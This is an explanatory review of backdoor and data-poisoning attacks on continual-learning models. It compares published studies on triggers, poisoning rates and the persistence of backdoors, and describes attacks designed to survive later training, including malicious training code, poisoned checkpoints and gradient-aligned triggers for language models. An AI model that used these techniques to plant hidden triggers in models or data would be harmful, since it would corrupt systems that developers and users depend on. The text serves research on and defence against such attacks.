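# Backdoor Attacks on Continual Learning from Several Data Suppliers

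## How does a model learn from several suppliers, and what is a backdoor?

A backdoor attack on continual learning is an attempt to plant a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that learns from one batch of data after another. The batches may come from different suppliers, such as companies, hospitals or individual users. A dishonest supplier can alter a few of its samples so that the model later gives an answer the supplier chose whenever a certain pattern appears in the input, but still handles ordinary inputs correctly. Most experiments on these attacks use image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a list.

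### Learning in sequence

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data of earlier tasks. Each task is a batch of data, often a set of new classes. The main attraction is that this could cost less than retraining the model from scratch. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that companies tend to retrain whole networks at intervals, on old and new data together, because quick updates on the new data alone do not work.

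When a neural network trains on new data, it can lose skills it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the current data. Nothing in this procedure protects the weight values that earlier tasks depended on. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues thought the damage might be mild, since many small adjustments could largely cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that it was drastic, even after little training on the new data. The same network can learn both tasks if it sees their samples mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

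How badly forgetting hurts depends on what the model has to decide at test time. Suppose a network first learns to tell pianos from guitars and later saxophones from violins. In task-incremental learning it always knows which pair is in question. In class-incremental learning it must choose among all the classes seen so far, here four instruments, without being told the task. (There is also domain-incremental learning, where the possible answers stay the same and the conditions change, as when a driving system meets new weather.)

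Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) measured the difference in *Three types of incremental learning*. One test, Split MNIST, divides images of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network with no protection against forgetting averaged 84.3 per cent accuracy when given each image's task and 19.9 per cent when it had to choose among all ten digits. The lower figure is about what a model would score if it classified only the two digits it learned last correctly. Training on all the digits at once gave 98.2 per cent.

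### Four ways of limiting forgetting

**Penalising changes to important weights.** After each task, the training program estimates how much each weight matters for what the network has learned, and then adds a cost for moving the important ones. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method of this kind, the quantity to minimise is roughly

loss on the new task + ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* its value at the end of the previous task and Fᵢ its estimated importance. A related method, Learning without Forgetting, penalises changes in the network's outputs instead. Both do well when the model knows the task: EWC reached 99.1 per cent on that version of Split MNIST. In the class-incremental version it reached 20.6, barely above no protection at all. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest a reason. The penalty preserves the ability to tell 0 from 1 while the network learns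 to tell 2 from 3, but at no point does the network compare a 1 with a 2. A finding about EWC from the easier scenario may therefore not carry over to class-incremental learning.

**Replaying old samples.** The developer keeps a small store of old samples, called a replay buffer, and mixes them into later training. The network minimises the loss on new and old samples together, which approximates joint training on all the data at once. With 100 stored images per class, plain replay reached 88.8 per cent accuracy on class-incremental Split MNIST. On the harder Split CIFAR-100, which divides a hundred classes of small photographs into ten tasks, it reached 37.6 per cent, against 7.7 without protection from forgetting and 49.8 for joint training. Some variants train a second network to generate imitations of old data, and others use the stored samples only to block updates that would raise the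 loss on them. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library that implements 19 continual-learning methods, still places replay among the leading approaches. Replay requires storage, repeated computation and keeping other people's data.

**Adding separate modules.** A developer can also give each task its own part of the network and freeze that part afterwards, so that later training cannot overwrite it. The number of weights then grows in proportion to the number of tasks, which *Teaching Prompts to Coordinate* (2025) counts as the main drawback. In class-incremental learning, the system must also work out which module an image needs. This requires distinguishing between tasks whose data the network was never trained on together, so the choice is itself a class-incremental problem, as the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues observes. *Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025), a survey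 of language and image-generating models, also lists module selection among the key challenges.

**Choosing from a prompt pool.** The newest of the four approaches starts from a large pre-trained model and keeps its weights frozen. Training adjusts only a final classifier and a pool of prompts, each paired with a key. Prompts here are small vectors that steer the model, not the written instructions that people type into a chatbot, and keys are vectors used to select them. *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea to continual learning with a method called L2P. The frozen model first converts an image into a vector of the same length as the keys. The system then picks the few prompts whose keys are closest to that vector, places them in front of the image data, and runs the whole sequence through the frozen model. The design encourages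 similar images to share prompts and dissimilar ones to use different prompts, which reduces interference between tasks. L2P adds about 0.1 per cent to the number of parameters and needs neither a replay buffer nor a task label.

Prompt pools are part of a wider shift towards methods that train few parameters and replay no earlier data, which *Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* (2026) attributes to the arrival of strong pre-trained models.

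Prompt-based methods are most useful where suppliers' data may not be stored. Replay requires keeping old samples, and both Wang and colleagues and *Information-Theoretic Complementary Prompts for Improved Continual Text Classification* (2025) describe it as unsuitable where privacy matters. Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2024), in *Attack On Prompt*, apply this point to training with several suppliers. For instance, a hospital might lend its scans for one round of training on condition that the developer deletes them afterwards. A prompt-based learner can meet that condition and still retain much of what it learned. Deleting the scans doesn't guarantee privacy, however, because the prompts were learned from them and might reveal something about them. Deletion also makes an attack harder to investigate, because a developer who begins to suspect the first supplier after the fifth task no longer has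 that supplier's images to inspect.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model assign inputs containing a particular pattern, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The model handles ordinary inputs normally. If f is the model and G(x) is the input x with the trigger added, the attacker wants f(x) to be the correct class and f(G(x)) to be the target class, whatever x shows.

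In an invented example, a supermarket chain trains a model to recognise produce at its self-service tills. Supplier A sends photographs of apples and pears for the first task, supplier B sends carrots and leeks for the second, and supplier C sends plums and cherries for the third. Supplier A puts a small blue sticker on the fruit in 20 of its 500 apple photographs. If the model learns to treat the sticker as strong evidence of apples, a customer can put one on a bag of cherries and pay the price of apples. The sticker is the trigger and "apple" is the target class. This rule also affects the classes from suppliers B and C, which did not tamper with their photographs.

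A trigger can be a fixed pattern, a pattern that varies from one input to the next, a real object in front of a camera or, for language models, particular words (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*). Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. Supplier A's is a clean-label attack because its doctored photographs do show apples, so a person checking pictures against labels would find no error. In a label-flip attack, the supplier would put the sticker on a leek and label it "apple". That teaches the rule more directly, since only the sticker can explain the label, but an inspector could see that the label is wrong.

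A trigger can look much like an adversarial perturbation, a change to an input at test time that makes a model err. Some perturbations are universal, meaning that one pattern causes errors on many different inputs. A perturbation exploits weaknesses left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor requires the attacker to change both the model and the input. A high success rate on the poisoned model alone therefore does not establish a backdoor. One can also test the supposed trigger on a model trained only on clean data, and if it also works there, poisoning is not needed to explain its effect. Nguyen and colleagues ran this check because triggers that an attacker optimises on a substitute model can turn into adversarial noise, against which conventional defences exist.

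A backdoor is a special case of data poisoning, which is any tampering with training data to change what a model learns. Other poisoning attacks aim to make the model worse in general or to make it forget a particular task. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes integrity violations, which cause incorrect output, from availability breakdowns, which disrupt timely and reliable access to a model. A backdoor is an integrity violation. A developer who tests the model on ordinary images may notice a general loss of accuracy but has little chance of noticing a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger.

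Continual learning methods that protect old knowledge do not distinguish between what the developer wanted the model to learn and what an attacker inserted. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that a weight penalty may preserve a backdoor, replaying a contaminated buffer may keep training the model on it, and freezing a module may keep later training from changing it. But later tasks change the parts of the model that remain trainable, so the model can also forget a backdoor. Persistence, the degree to which a backdoor keeps working after training on later, clean tasks, therefore has to be measured by experiment.

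### What the attacker controls and knows

NIST's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Studies of continual learning assume attackers with very different capabilities and knowledge, and these assumptions determine how far a result applies to an ordinary data supplier.

The weakest attacker controls only its own data. In the setting of Nguyen and colleagues, each class comes from a different supplier, and the attacker supplies only the target class. It can alter some of its images but not their labels. It cannot see the other suppliers' images and does not know how many tasks will follow. It also has no access to the model or the training procedure, which makes the attack "black-box". Lin and colleagues allow wider contamination, in which every task may contain a small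 proportion of poisoned samples and their labels may be altered too. That would fit several dishonest suppliers, or one that contributes to every batch.

An attacker who controls the training code can influence the whole sequence of tasks, because the same code runs for every task. A supplier of a single batch cannot do this. Guo and colleagues consider an adversary who plants altered code in a public repository, from which developers copy it without reading it. The code changes how the program computes its loss and inserts triggers into training samples. The attacker never sees the data and does not know the exact training settings, but may know the type of network or the kind of data.

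A third route is a pre-trained checkpoint, a file of saved weights that other developers download and build on. In the version Guo and colleagues study, the attacker fully controls the training of one task, including its data, loss and resulting weights, and all other training is honest. Such downloads are routine. The model-sharing site Hugging Face reported more than 600 million in August 2023.

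In the supermarket example, supplier A has only photographs, so it cannot carry out an attack that requires adjusting individual weights, even if that attack would survive later training. It is safer to infer that an attack available to a supplier is also available to someone who controls the whole training of a task, since that person can do anything the supplier could do with the task's data.

### Measuring an attack

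Two figures describe the outcome of an attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of an honestly trained model, so an attack has to be judged on both. For example, a model that called everything an apple would have an ASR of 100 per cent, but its clean accuracy would be too low for use at the till.

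In continual learning, both figures also depend on when they are measured, because the model changes with every task. Nguyen and colleagues compute them after task t as averages over the data of tasks 1 to t. Suppose the supermarket tests its model after the third task by adding the blue sticker to 100 test photographs from each task, leaving out apples because they would count as successes even without a backdoor.

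| Task | Triggered test images | Classified as apples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (supplier A) | 100 pears | 100 | 100% |
| 2 (supplier B) | 100 carrots and leeks | 90 | 90% |
| 3 (supplier C) | 100 plums and cherries | 50 | 50% |
| Average | | | 80% |

The average of 80 per cent hides the weak result on the third task. A backdoor that scored 80 on every task would have the same average but be a rather different threat. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about average accuracy in their 2024 chapter. A model that scores 0 per cent on one task and 100 on the next has the same average as one that scores 100 and then 0. When images from all tasks are pooled, the overall ASR also depends on how many come from each task. If the supermarket had tested 400 plums and cherries instead of 100, with the same 50 per cent success, the pooled ASR would have been 65 per cent.

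The table also doesn't show the cause of the weakness. Training on supplier C's clean photographs may have weakened the backdoor, or the sticker may never have worked well on small dark fruit. Repeating the test on the same pears after each task would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the result for the pears stayed at 100 per cent throughout, general forgetting of the backdoor would be an unlikely cause.

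The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker tampered with, and it depends on which samples are counted. Supplier A tampered with 20 photographs, which is 4 per cent of its 500 apple photographs and 2 per cent of the 1,000 photographs it delivered. If the other two suppliers also send 1,000 each, it is about 0.7 per cent of the whole training set. This last figure falls with every new task, even though the attack stays the same.

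An attack can look much smaller when the poisoned images are counted as a share of the whole dataset rather than of one supplier's data. Nguyen and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the attacker's own class, but in their experiments they express the maximum of 25 poisoned images as 0.1 per cent of ImageNet-R and 0.5 per cent of CUB200, two image collections with 200 classes each. Those percentages imply roughly 25,000 and 5,000 training images, or about 125 and 25 per class. On average, the attacker therefore poisoned about a fifth of its class in ImageNet-R and nearly all of it in CUB200. A developer who inspected that supplier's delivery would have a much higher proportion of poisoned images to find than the published percentages suggest.

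## Can poisoned data change what a model learned earlier?

In the supermarket example, the dishonest supplier came first and its backdoor affected classes that arrived later. A backdoor can also affect classes the model learned earlier. Suppose supplier C, which delivers plums and cherries for the third task, draws a green dot on some plum photographs and labels them "cherries". If the model learns that a green dot means cherries, it may give the same answer for an apple with a green dot, although nobody tampered with the apple photographs. Early research on backdoors in continual learning, from 2020 to 2022, focused on such attacks.

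### A grey square on handwritten digits

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units, trained with EWC. They tested the attack on two sequences of five tasks, both made from MNIST's handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task after the first shuffles the pixels in its own fixed order. In the task-incremental version of Split MNIST, each task contains two digits.

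The researchers left the first task's training data alone. In later tasks they put a small grey square in the corner of some images, gave these images a wrong label and added them to the training data in an amount equal to 1 per cent of the task's data. On permuted MNIST the wrong label was always 0. After the fifth task they put the same square on some of the first task's test images.

When the attacker poisoned all four later tasks, the network classified 98.0 per cent of the first task's ordinary images correctly, about the same as without an attack. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6 per cent. It fell only to 91.4 per cent when the attacker poisoned just the last task.

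These figures mix marked and unmarked images. If the network did as well as before on the unmarked half, it still recognised about 85 per cent of the marked images after one poisoned task and about 39 per cent after four. The attacker therefore fell well short of the "complete control" the paper claims. On Split MNIST, the same calculation gives about 54 per cent, close to guessing between two digits, whether the attacker had poisoned one, two or four tasks.

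Umer and colleagues did not report how the square affects a network trained only on clean data. On permuted MNIST the damage grew with the number of poisoned tasks, so the poisoning probably caused most of it. On Split MNIST the damage did not grow, so without that result it is harder to tell whether the poisoning or the square alone caused it.

### What "false memory" means

The paper borrows the term "false memory" from psychology, where misleading information given after an event can distort a person's memory of it. In a continual learner, a false memory is a wrong association that the model applies to a task whose own training data nobody altered. This can happen because the tasks share weights, so a network that learned to connect the square with 0 in the fifth task may also do so when the square appears on an image from the first.

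Umer and colleagues also call the effect "targeted forgetting", which is misleading because the network still recognises the first task's digits when the square is absent. The effect is a backdoor that the attacker plants in one task and uses in another.

They argue that EWC helps the attacker by protecting misinformation along with everything else. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. In every variant, the attacker poisoned the last task, and they tested the model immediately afterwards. The results show that misinformation can affect an earlier task, but not whether it survives later clean training.

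### From a visible mark to an invisible one

A person looking through the training images could have noticed the grey square. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) replaced it with a faint frame around the edge of the image. The frame raised black pixels to 0.03 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People cannot see this difference, but it changes the pixel values that the network takes as input.

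The study covered five learners. EWC, Online EWC and synaptic intelligence all penalise changes to important weights. Deep generative replay (DGR) and a variant of it replay generated imitations of old data. The attacker again poisoned 1 per cent of every task except the first. On rotation MNIST, where each task shows the ten digits at a different angle, first-task accuracy fell from 87–97 per cent to 10–12 per cent across the five learners. Every test image had the frame except the zeros, which were the target class, so an accuracy near 10 per cent means that the models assigned almost all framed images to that class.

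Such a faint mark may have been enough partly because of how the EWC penalty works. The edges of MNIST images are almost always black, which the network receives as zeros, so the weights attached to those pixels hardly affect the loss and EWC gives them little protection. Later training can then use them to learn the trigger. Photographs rarely have such unused areas.

Generative replay was harder to attack because it keeps training the network on clean imitations of the first task's images, which counteract the false association. Umer and Polikar therefore took images from the first task, added the frame and a false label, and hid them in the data for later tasks. The attacker no longer needs to tamper with the first task's training set, but does need similar images.

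An inspector could notice this attack even though the frame is invisible. In the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, the last delivery should contain only 8s and 9s, but the inspector would also see digits from the first task, with a label that does not belong in that delivery.

A year later, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, restricted the attacker to 1 per cent of the last task's data. They also added two sets of colour images, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles). The table gives some of their results for the first task.

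| Data | Scenario | Learner | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation MNIST | Domain-incremental | EWC | 88% | 10% |
| Rotation MNIST | Domain-incremental | DGR | 95% | 11% |
| Split SVHN | Domain-incremental | DGR | 63% | 14% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Domain-incremental | DGR | 81% | 40% |
| Rotation MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 73% | 8% |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | DGR | 84% | 43% |

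Accuracy stayed higher on the split datasets partly because only one of the first task's two classes carried the trigger. On Split CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99 per cent for DGR and 100 per cent for its variant. On Split SVHN, it was 98 and 100 per cent, but these results are harder to interpret because DGR got only 63 per cent of the first task right without an attack, so it would probably have given some of the marked images the attacker's answer anyway. Accuracy on the other four tasks stayed within about five percentage points of its normal level throughout.

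The later attack was less visible than the grey square and much more effective when only one task was poisoned. However, the two studies used different tasks and tested different learners, so the improvement may not be due to the frame.

### Forgetting without a trigger

An attacker may instead want the model to fail on ordinary images from earlier tasks. This attack needs no trigger at test time, but the damage is easier to notice than a backdoor.

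**Poisoned generative replay.** Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, used a backdoor to cause forgetting. Their attacker alters each task's training data as it arrives. The attacker cannot see the victim's weights or generated images, and prepares the attack on substitute models.

The attacker puts triggers on some images and gives them wrong labels. Each trigger depends on the image that carries it, so it is hard for a generator to imitate. At first the classifier handles clean images correctly, like any backdoored model. When the generator later reproduces the old task, it loses most of the triggers but keeps the wrong labels. The classifier then trains on wrongly labeled images without triggers and begins to misclassify real clean images.

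On Split MNIST, accuracy on a task was nearly 100 per cent while the model was learning it and fell to around 25 per cent after the model moved on. On Split CIFAR-10, it fell to zero. A separate test supports the explanation. When 90 per cent of the generator's training images carried these variable triggers, only about 40 per cent of its output did. A fixed white square, by contrast, appeared in the output at almost its original rate. Filtering out unusual generated images helped a little, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50 per cent.

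The attacker needed a large share of the data. A quarter of each task's images carried a trigger and a wrong label, and another 15 per cent carried a trigger with the correct label. When Kang and colleagues reduced both shares to 5 per cent, accuracy on past tasks stayed above 70 per cent. But accuracy fell to 35 per cent in another experiment at the same rate, where the substitute classifier had a different design from the victim's. One would expect a less faithful substitute to weaken the attack, so the outcome at low rates is uncertain.

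*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who has the model's current weights and the clean data for the next task. The attacker has no data from earlier tasks and does not know which continual-learning method the developer uses. An ordinary supplier would have the weights only if the developer shared or published the model.

The attacker first uses the weights to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old training images. It then adds noise to the new images, without changing their labels, so that training on them moves the weights in a direction that harms the old tasks. In simplified form, it looks for noise that maximises

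loss on the old tasks − η × loss on the new task

after the model has trained on the noisy images, subject to a limit on how far each pixel may change. With η at zero the attacker ignores the new task. A larger η preserves more accuracy on it, so that the developer is less likely to become suspicious.

The experiments used ResNet-18, a standard image network of moderate size, and five methods that penalise weight changes. The following results are for EWC on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

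| Data for the last task | Average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise | 12.2 points | 57.5% |
| Attack that tries to preserve the new task | 24.7 points | 42.2% |
| Attack that ignores the new task | 29.1 points | 25.5% |

Even the more careful attack caused a loss of 26 points on the new task, which a developer would be likely to notice. Noise of this strength is also hard to overlook in a photograph. With the noise limited to 0.1, the careful attack caused a loss of only 9.5 points on earlier tasks. Random noise also accounts for part of the damage. For RWALK, another of the learners, random noise at the higher limit did more harm to earlier CIFAR-100 tasks than the attack that ignored the new task (25.5 points against 21.6). In most other comparisons, BrainWash did considerably more damage than random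 noise, so its central claim holds.

An insider can cause forgetting without altering any data. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) considers an insider who controls only which samples the training program draws from the replay buffer, which a data supplier cannot control. This insider can read the stored labels and logs of the model's recent errors, but cannot change images, labels or weights.

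The insider replays some classes more often, so that the model trains less on others. To avoid detection, the insider keeps the number of replayed samples fixed and the mix of classes close to normal. The insider chooses the mix p that maximises Σ u꜀p꜀ while keeping its distance from the normal mix p₀ below a set limit. Here p꜀ is the share of class c, and u꜀ is an estimate of the harm done by replaying it, based on the model's recent loss on that class.

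The less conspicuous of two versions of the attack reduced final accuracy under plain replay from 50.4 to 29.3 per cent on Split CIFAR-10 and from 35.2 to 20.3 per cent on Split CIFAR-100. Accuracy also fell sharply under three more elaborate replay methods. The explanation for these losses is less certain. For one of the three methods on Split CIFAR-10, altering the mix without favouring harmful classes reduced accuracy from 65.2 to 45.1 per cent, while the full attack reduced it to 34.2 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the loss therefore occurred without favouring harmful classes, which is supposed to be what makes the attack effective.

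Sharshar and colleagues also ran BrainWash against plain replay on Split CIFAR-10, and final accuracy fell to 25.5 per cent. This is some evidence that storing old samples does not by itself protect a model from BrainWash. The attack's inventors had tested it only on methods with weight penalties.

### How far the results apply to current systems

The experiments of 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because they used small images and learners that performed poorly even without an attacker. Umer and Polikar did not attack class-incremental versions of SVHN and CIFAR-10, because generative replay already failed on them. BrainWash used larger networks, but its models were told which task each image came from, so the published losses may not carry over to class-incremental learning.

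Larger networks do not seem to remove the problem. In the Amnesia study, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell from 48.1 to 25.6 per cent for a small vision transformer and from 51.7 to 27.9 per cent for ConvNeXt-Base, a larger modern image network. However, those tests used small images and an insider who controlled replay.

None of these studies attacked a prompt pool on a frozen pre-trained model. This kind of learner has no replay buffer for Amnesia to exploit and no generator for Kang and colleagues' attack to corrupt. Its main weights are also fixed, so an attack like BrainWash can overwrite less. But later tasks can still change the shared prompts and the final classifier. The older results are therefore a reason to test these systems for false memories, but they can't be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

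Even a low poisoning rate can require many images. One per cent of a permuted MNIST task is about 600 images, because each task reuses MNIST's 60,000 training digits. The average ImageNet-R class has only 150 images, including test images, so a supplier of one such class could not provide that many.

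## Do backdoors survive later training?

An early supplier's backdoor has to survive training on later suppliers' data. In the supermarket example, supplier A's sticker is useful only if it still makes the model answer "apple" after training on clean photographs of carrots, leeks, plums and cherries. Two studies seem to disagree about how likely this is. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners*, report that an ordinary backdoor planted in one task spreads to the others, while Guo and colleagues report that existing attacks do not persist.

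### Backdoors that spread

Zhong and colleagues tested eleven continual learners, also called incremental learners. XdG assigns each task its own random subset of the network's neurons. EWC, Online EWC, synaptic intelligence and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalise changes to weights or outputs. The other six replay old data, either as generated imitations (DGR and two relatives) or as stored samples (experience replay, A-GEM and iCaRL). The study covered task-, domain- and class-incremental learning but did not test every learner in each. It left the penalty methods out of the class-incremental tests because they perform poorly there even without an attacker.

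The main experiments used permuted MNIST with ten tasks. The attacker, who saw only the current task's data, took 5 per cent of that task's training images, put a small checkerboard in the corner of each, changed their labels to the task's first class and added them to the training set. The researchers poisoned either the first or last task, then tested the model on images from all ten, with and without the checkerboard.

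They report accuracy on the marked images instead of the ASR because their attacker wanted any wrong answer. Low accuracy shows that the trigger causes errors, but not which wrong answers the model gives. The poisoned images in these tests all carried one label, so the model probably gave that label in most of its errors. Still, the figures are not directly comparable with the ASRs in other studies.

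On the poisoned task, accuracy on marked images fell to nearly zero for every learner. With DGR, poisoning the first task had the same effect on all nine later tasks. Poisoning the last task reduced accuracy on marked images from earlier tasks by only about 30 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that what the model has already learned from clean images competes with a trigger that arrives later. A trigger that comes first has no such competition, and the learner's protection against forgetting then helps preserve it.

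DGR also helped the attacker more directly. When the researchers poisoned the 0s and 1s in the first task of Split MNIST, the generator later drew the checkerboard on 2s and 3s as well, although nobody had tampered with those digits. This fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that a generator reproduces a fixed square at almost its original rate. Because the developer's own replay kept poisoning the later training, the DGR result does not show that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data alone.

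The attack worked with very few images against EWC, which has no generator. Zhong and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate in steps from 5 per cent of one task's training set to 0.1 per cent, or about 60 images. When they poisoned the first task at the lowest rate, EWC's accuracy on marked images averaged 14.5 per cent over the ten tasks, about 80 per cent below the result without an attack. They also tried the checkerboard on models trained only on clean data, a check missing from the 2020 study of the grey square.

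Several dishonest suppliers can split the poisoning between them. In another experiment, the attacker poisoned tasks 2, 5 and 8 at 1 per cent each, which did similar or greater damage than poisoning a single task at 5 per cent. The full checkerboard still worked at test time when each poisoned task contained only two of its rows. The paper also calculates that if each of ten tasks has an independent 30 per cent chance of being poisoned, the chance that at least one is poisoned is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the 30 per cent is an assumption.

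The attack was weaker in two cases. In task-incremental learning, it largely failed against XdG, because the parts of the network that XdG assigns to different tasks overlap little. The backdoor also spread less strongly on Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100 than on the digits. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the learners, which perform poorly on these photographs, forgot the backdoor along with everything else. They expect better learners to be more vulnerable, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

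### Backdoors that fade

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, found that backdoors faded in models that were repeatedly fine-tuned, or trained further on new data. They poisoned a network once, then updated it repeatedly with clean images, each time rotated a little further or shifted slightly in colour. The ASR of three ordinary attacks declined gradually, while clean accuracy stayed level. But these updates included no protection against forgetting, so the result may not hold for a continual learner that has it.

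Guo and colleagues tested three existing attacks on continual learners. BadNets uses a fixed patch, a "dynamic" attack varies its trigger from image to image, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack with a faint trigger. They planted each backdoor in the first task of Split CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 with LwF, and tracked it through five tasks.

The paper's most striking evidence is a set of attention maps, which show the image regions that most influenced the model's answer. For a picture of a dog with a trigger in the corner, the maps at first highlight the trigger, and the model answers "cat". After two or three more tasks, they highlight the dog's face, and the model answers "dog". In a similar set of maps for DGR, Narcissus failed at the second task, BadNets at the third and the dynamic attack at the fourth. The paper concludes from this evidence that existing backdoor attacks do not persist.

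That conclusion is too strong, because the maps show only one dog. The example is also odd, since in another of the paper's experiments the first task consists of aeroplanes and cars, and a model trained only on those could not answer "cat", though perhaps the order of the classes differed. Under LwF the attacks still usually succeeded, with an average ASR over all five tasks of 75 per cent for BadNets, 74 for the dynamic attack and 73 for Narcissus.

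The averages could conceal a large decline. An ASR that fell evenly from 100 per cent after the first task to 50 after the fifth would average 75. The ASR also depends on which test images are counted. Each of these tasks has only two classes, so if the test images include some that already belong to the target class, even a model that ignores the trigger can reach about 50 per cent. Guo and colleagues report a marked decrease as training went on, and *BadGCL* (2026), which presents an attack designed to avoid such decay, describes a similar pattern in continual learning on graphs. The evidence therefore supports fading, but it doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are useless after a few tasks.

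The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhong and colleagues found strong persistence on permuted digits but a weaker effect on CIFAR photographs, and the decline that Guo and colleagues report was also on CIFAR photographs.

### Why later training erases a backdoor

Clean data contain no trigger, so training on them neither penalizes nor reinforces the backdoor directly. The backdoor changes as a side effect of learning something else, as any previously learned behavior does.

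A little calculus shows when this side effect is harmful to the backdoor. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs go to the target class, and let g_b be its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on the new clean data. One small training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_c, and the backdoor loss becomes approximately

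L_b − η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. If the new task hardly uses the weights the backdoor depends on, the product is close to zero and the backdoor changes little.

Suppose the supermarket's network recognises supplier A's sticker with weights that respond to small blue patches. Training on carrots may not change those weights, but training on plums may, because a blue patch is now useful evidence of a plum. Training on plums will therefore weaken the link between blue patches and apples.

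An experiment on language models by Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, fits this account. They measured how well the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task agreed, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. With an ordinary trigger the agreement was 0.20, and clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 100 to 70 per cent. With a trigger optimised for agreement it was 0.60, and the ASR stayed at 100 per cent. The comparison has only two points, and the triggers may have differed in other ways. Also, 0.20 is positive, so by the formula the first backdoor should have grown slightly stronger, but it weakened. However, the formula describes only one small step, and Cui and colleagues measured gradients only at the model's last layer of token embeddings.

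### Why protecting old knowledge can preserve it

If the first task contained poisoned samples, EWC estimates each weight's importance for a network that has learned both the task and the backdoor. The weights that carry the backdoor may then count as important, either because the poisoned samples depend on them or because ordinary classification uses them too. If so, the penalty keeps them near their old values during later training, which helps the backdoor persist and leaves the network less flexible for learning new tasks.

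LwF instead keeps the network's outputs on the new task's images close to what they were before. Those images have no trigger on them, so LwF can preserve ordinary behaviour without preserving the response to a trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) supports this indirectly. It studies distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs, and finds that conventional backdoors rely on parts of the network that clean images barely activate. A model that copies the outputs on clean images therefore usually does not inherit the backdoor. This may be one reason the ordinary attacks faded under LwF. Guo and colleagues compared those attacks only under LwF and DGR, so their results do not show how the same backdoors would have fared under EWC.

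They did measure how much the weights of important neurons change. After training ResNet-18 on the first task of Split CIFAR-10, they picked 200 neurons that were important for that task, using the same kind of estimate as EWC, and 200 others at random. They then trained the model on four more tasks. The weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average and those of the random ones by 0.36, and the gap widened with each task. An appendix gives averages of 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same experiment. The important neurons changed less in both sets of figures, but it is uncertain whether the difference was a factor of three or seven.

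The learner in this test was A-GEM, which has no penalty on weight changes, so a penalty cannot explain the stability. Guo and colleagues found that different tasks relied on largely separate neurons, with at most 6.4 per cent overlap between any two tasks. Later tasks therefore did not require much change to the neurons that the first task used, which corresponds to the near-zero product in the formula. Penalties seem to add to the effect. In a smaller network trained on Split MNIST, the researchers' measure of overall weight change was 3.93 for EWC and 9.52 for A-GEM.

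### Two attacks built to persist

Guo and colleagues used these observations to design two attacks, both of which need more access than a data supplier has.

The **blind task backdoor** relies on the altered training code described earlier. The code makes the model learn clean and triggered samples together and limits how far the loss on earlier tasks may rise, which protects the old backdoor as well as the old skills. Because every task is trained with the altered loss, later training is also compromised, and the results for this attack measure how well malicious code can maintain a backdoor rather than how well a backdoor survives on its own.

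In the **latent task backdoor**, the checkpoint attack, the attacker corrupts the training of only one task. The attacker estimates which neurons matter most for that task and makes the model's response to the trigger depend on their weights. Ideally the attacker would choose the neurons that stay most stable over the whole task sequence, but they cannot be identified after seeing only one task. The important neurons serve as a substitute because the researchers found that the two groups overlap considerably.

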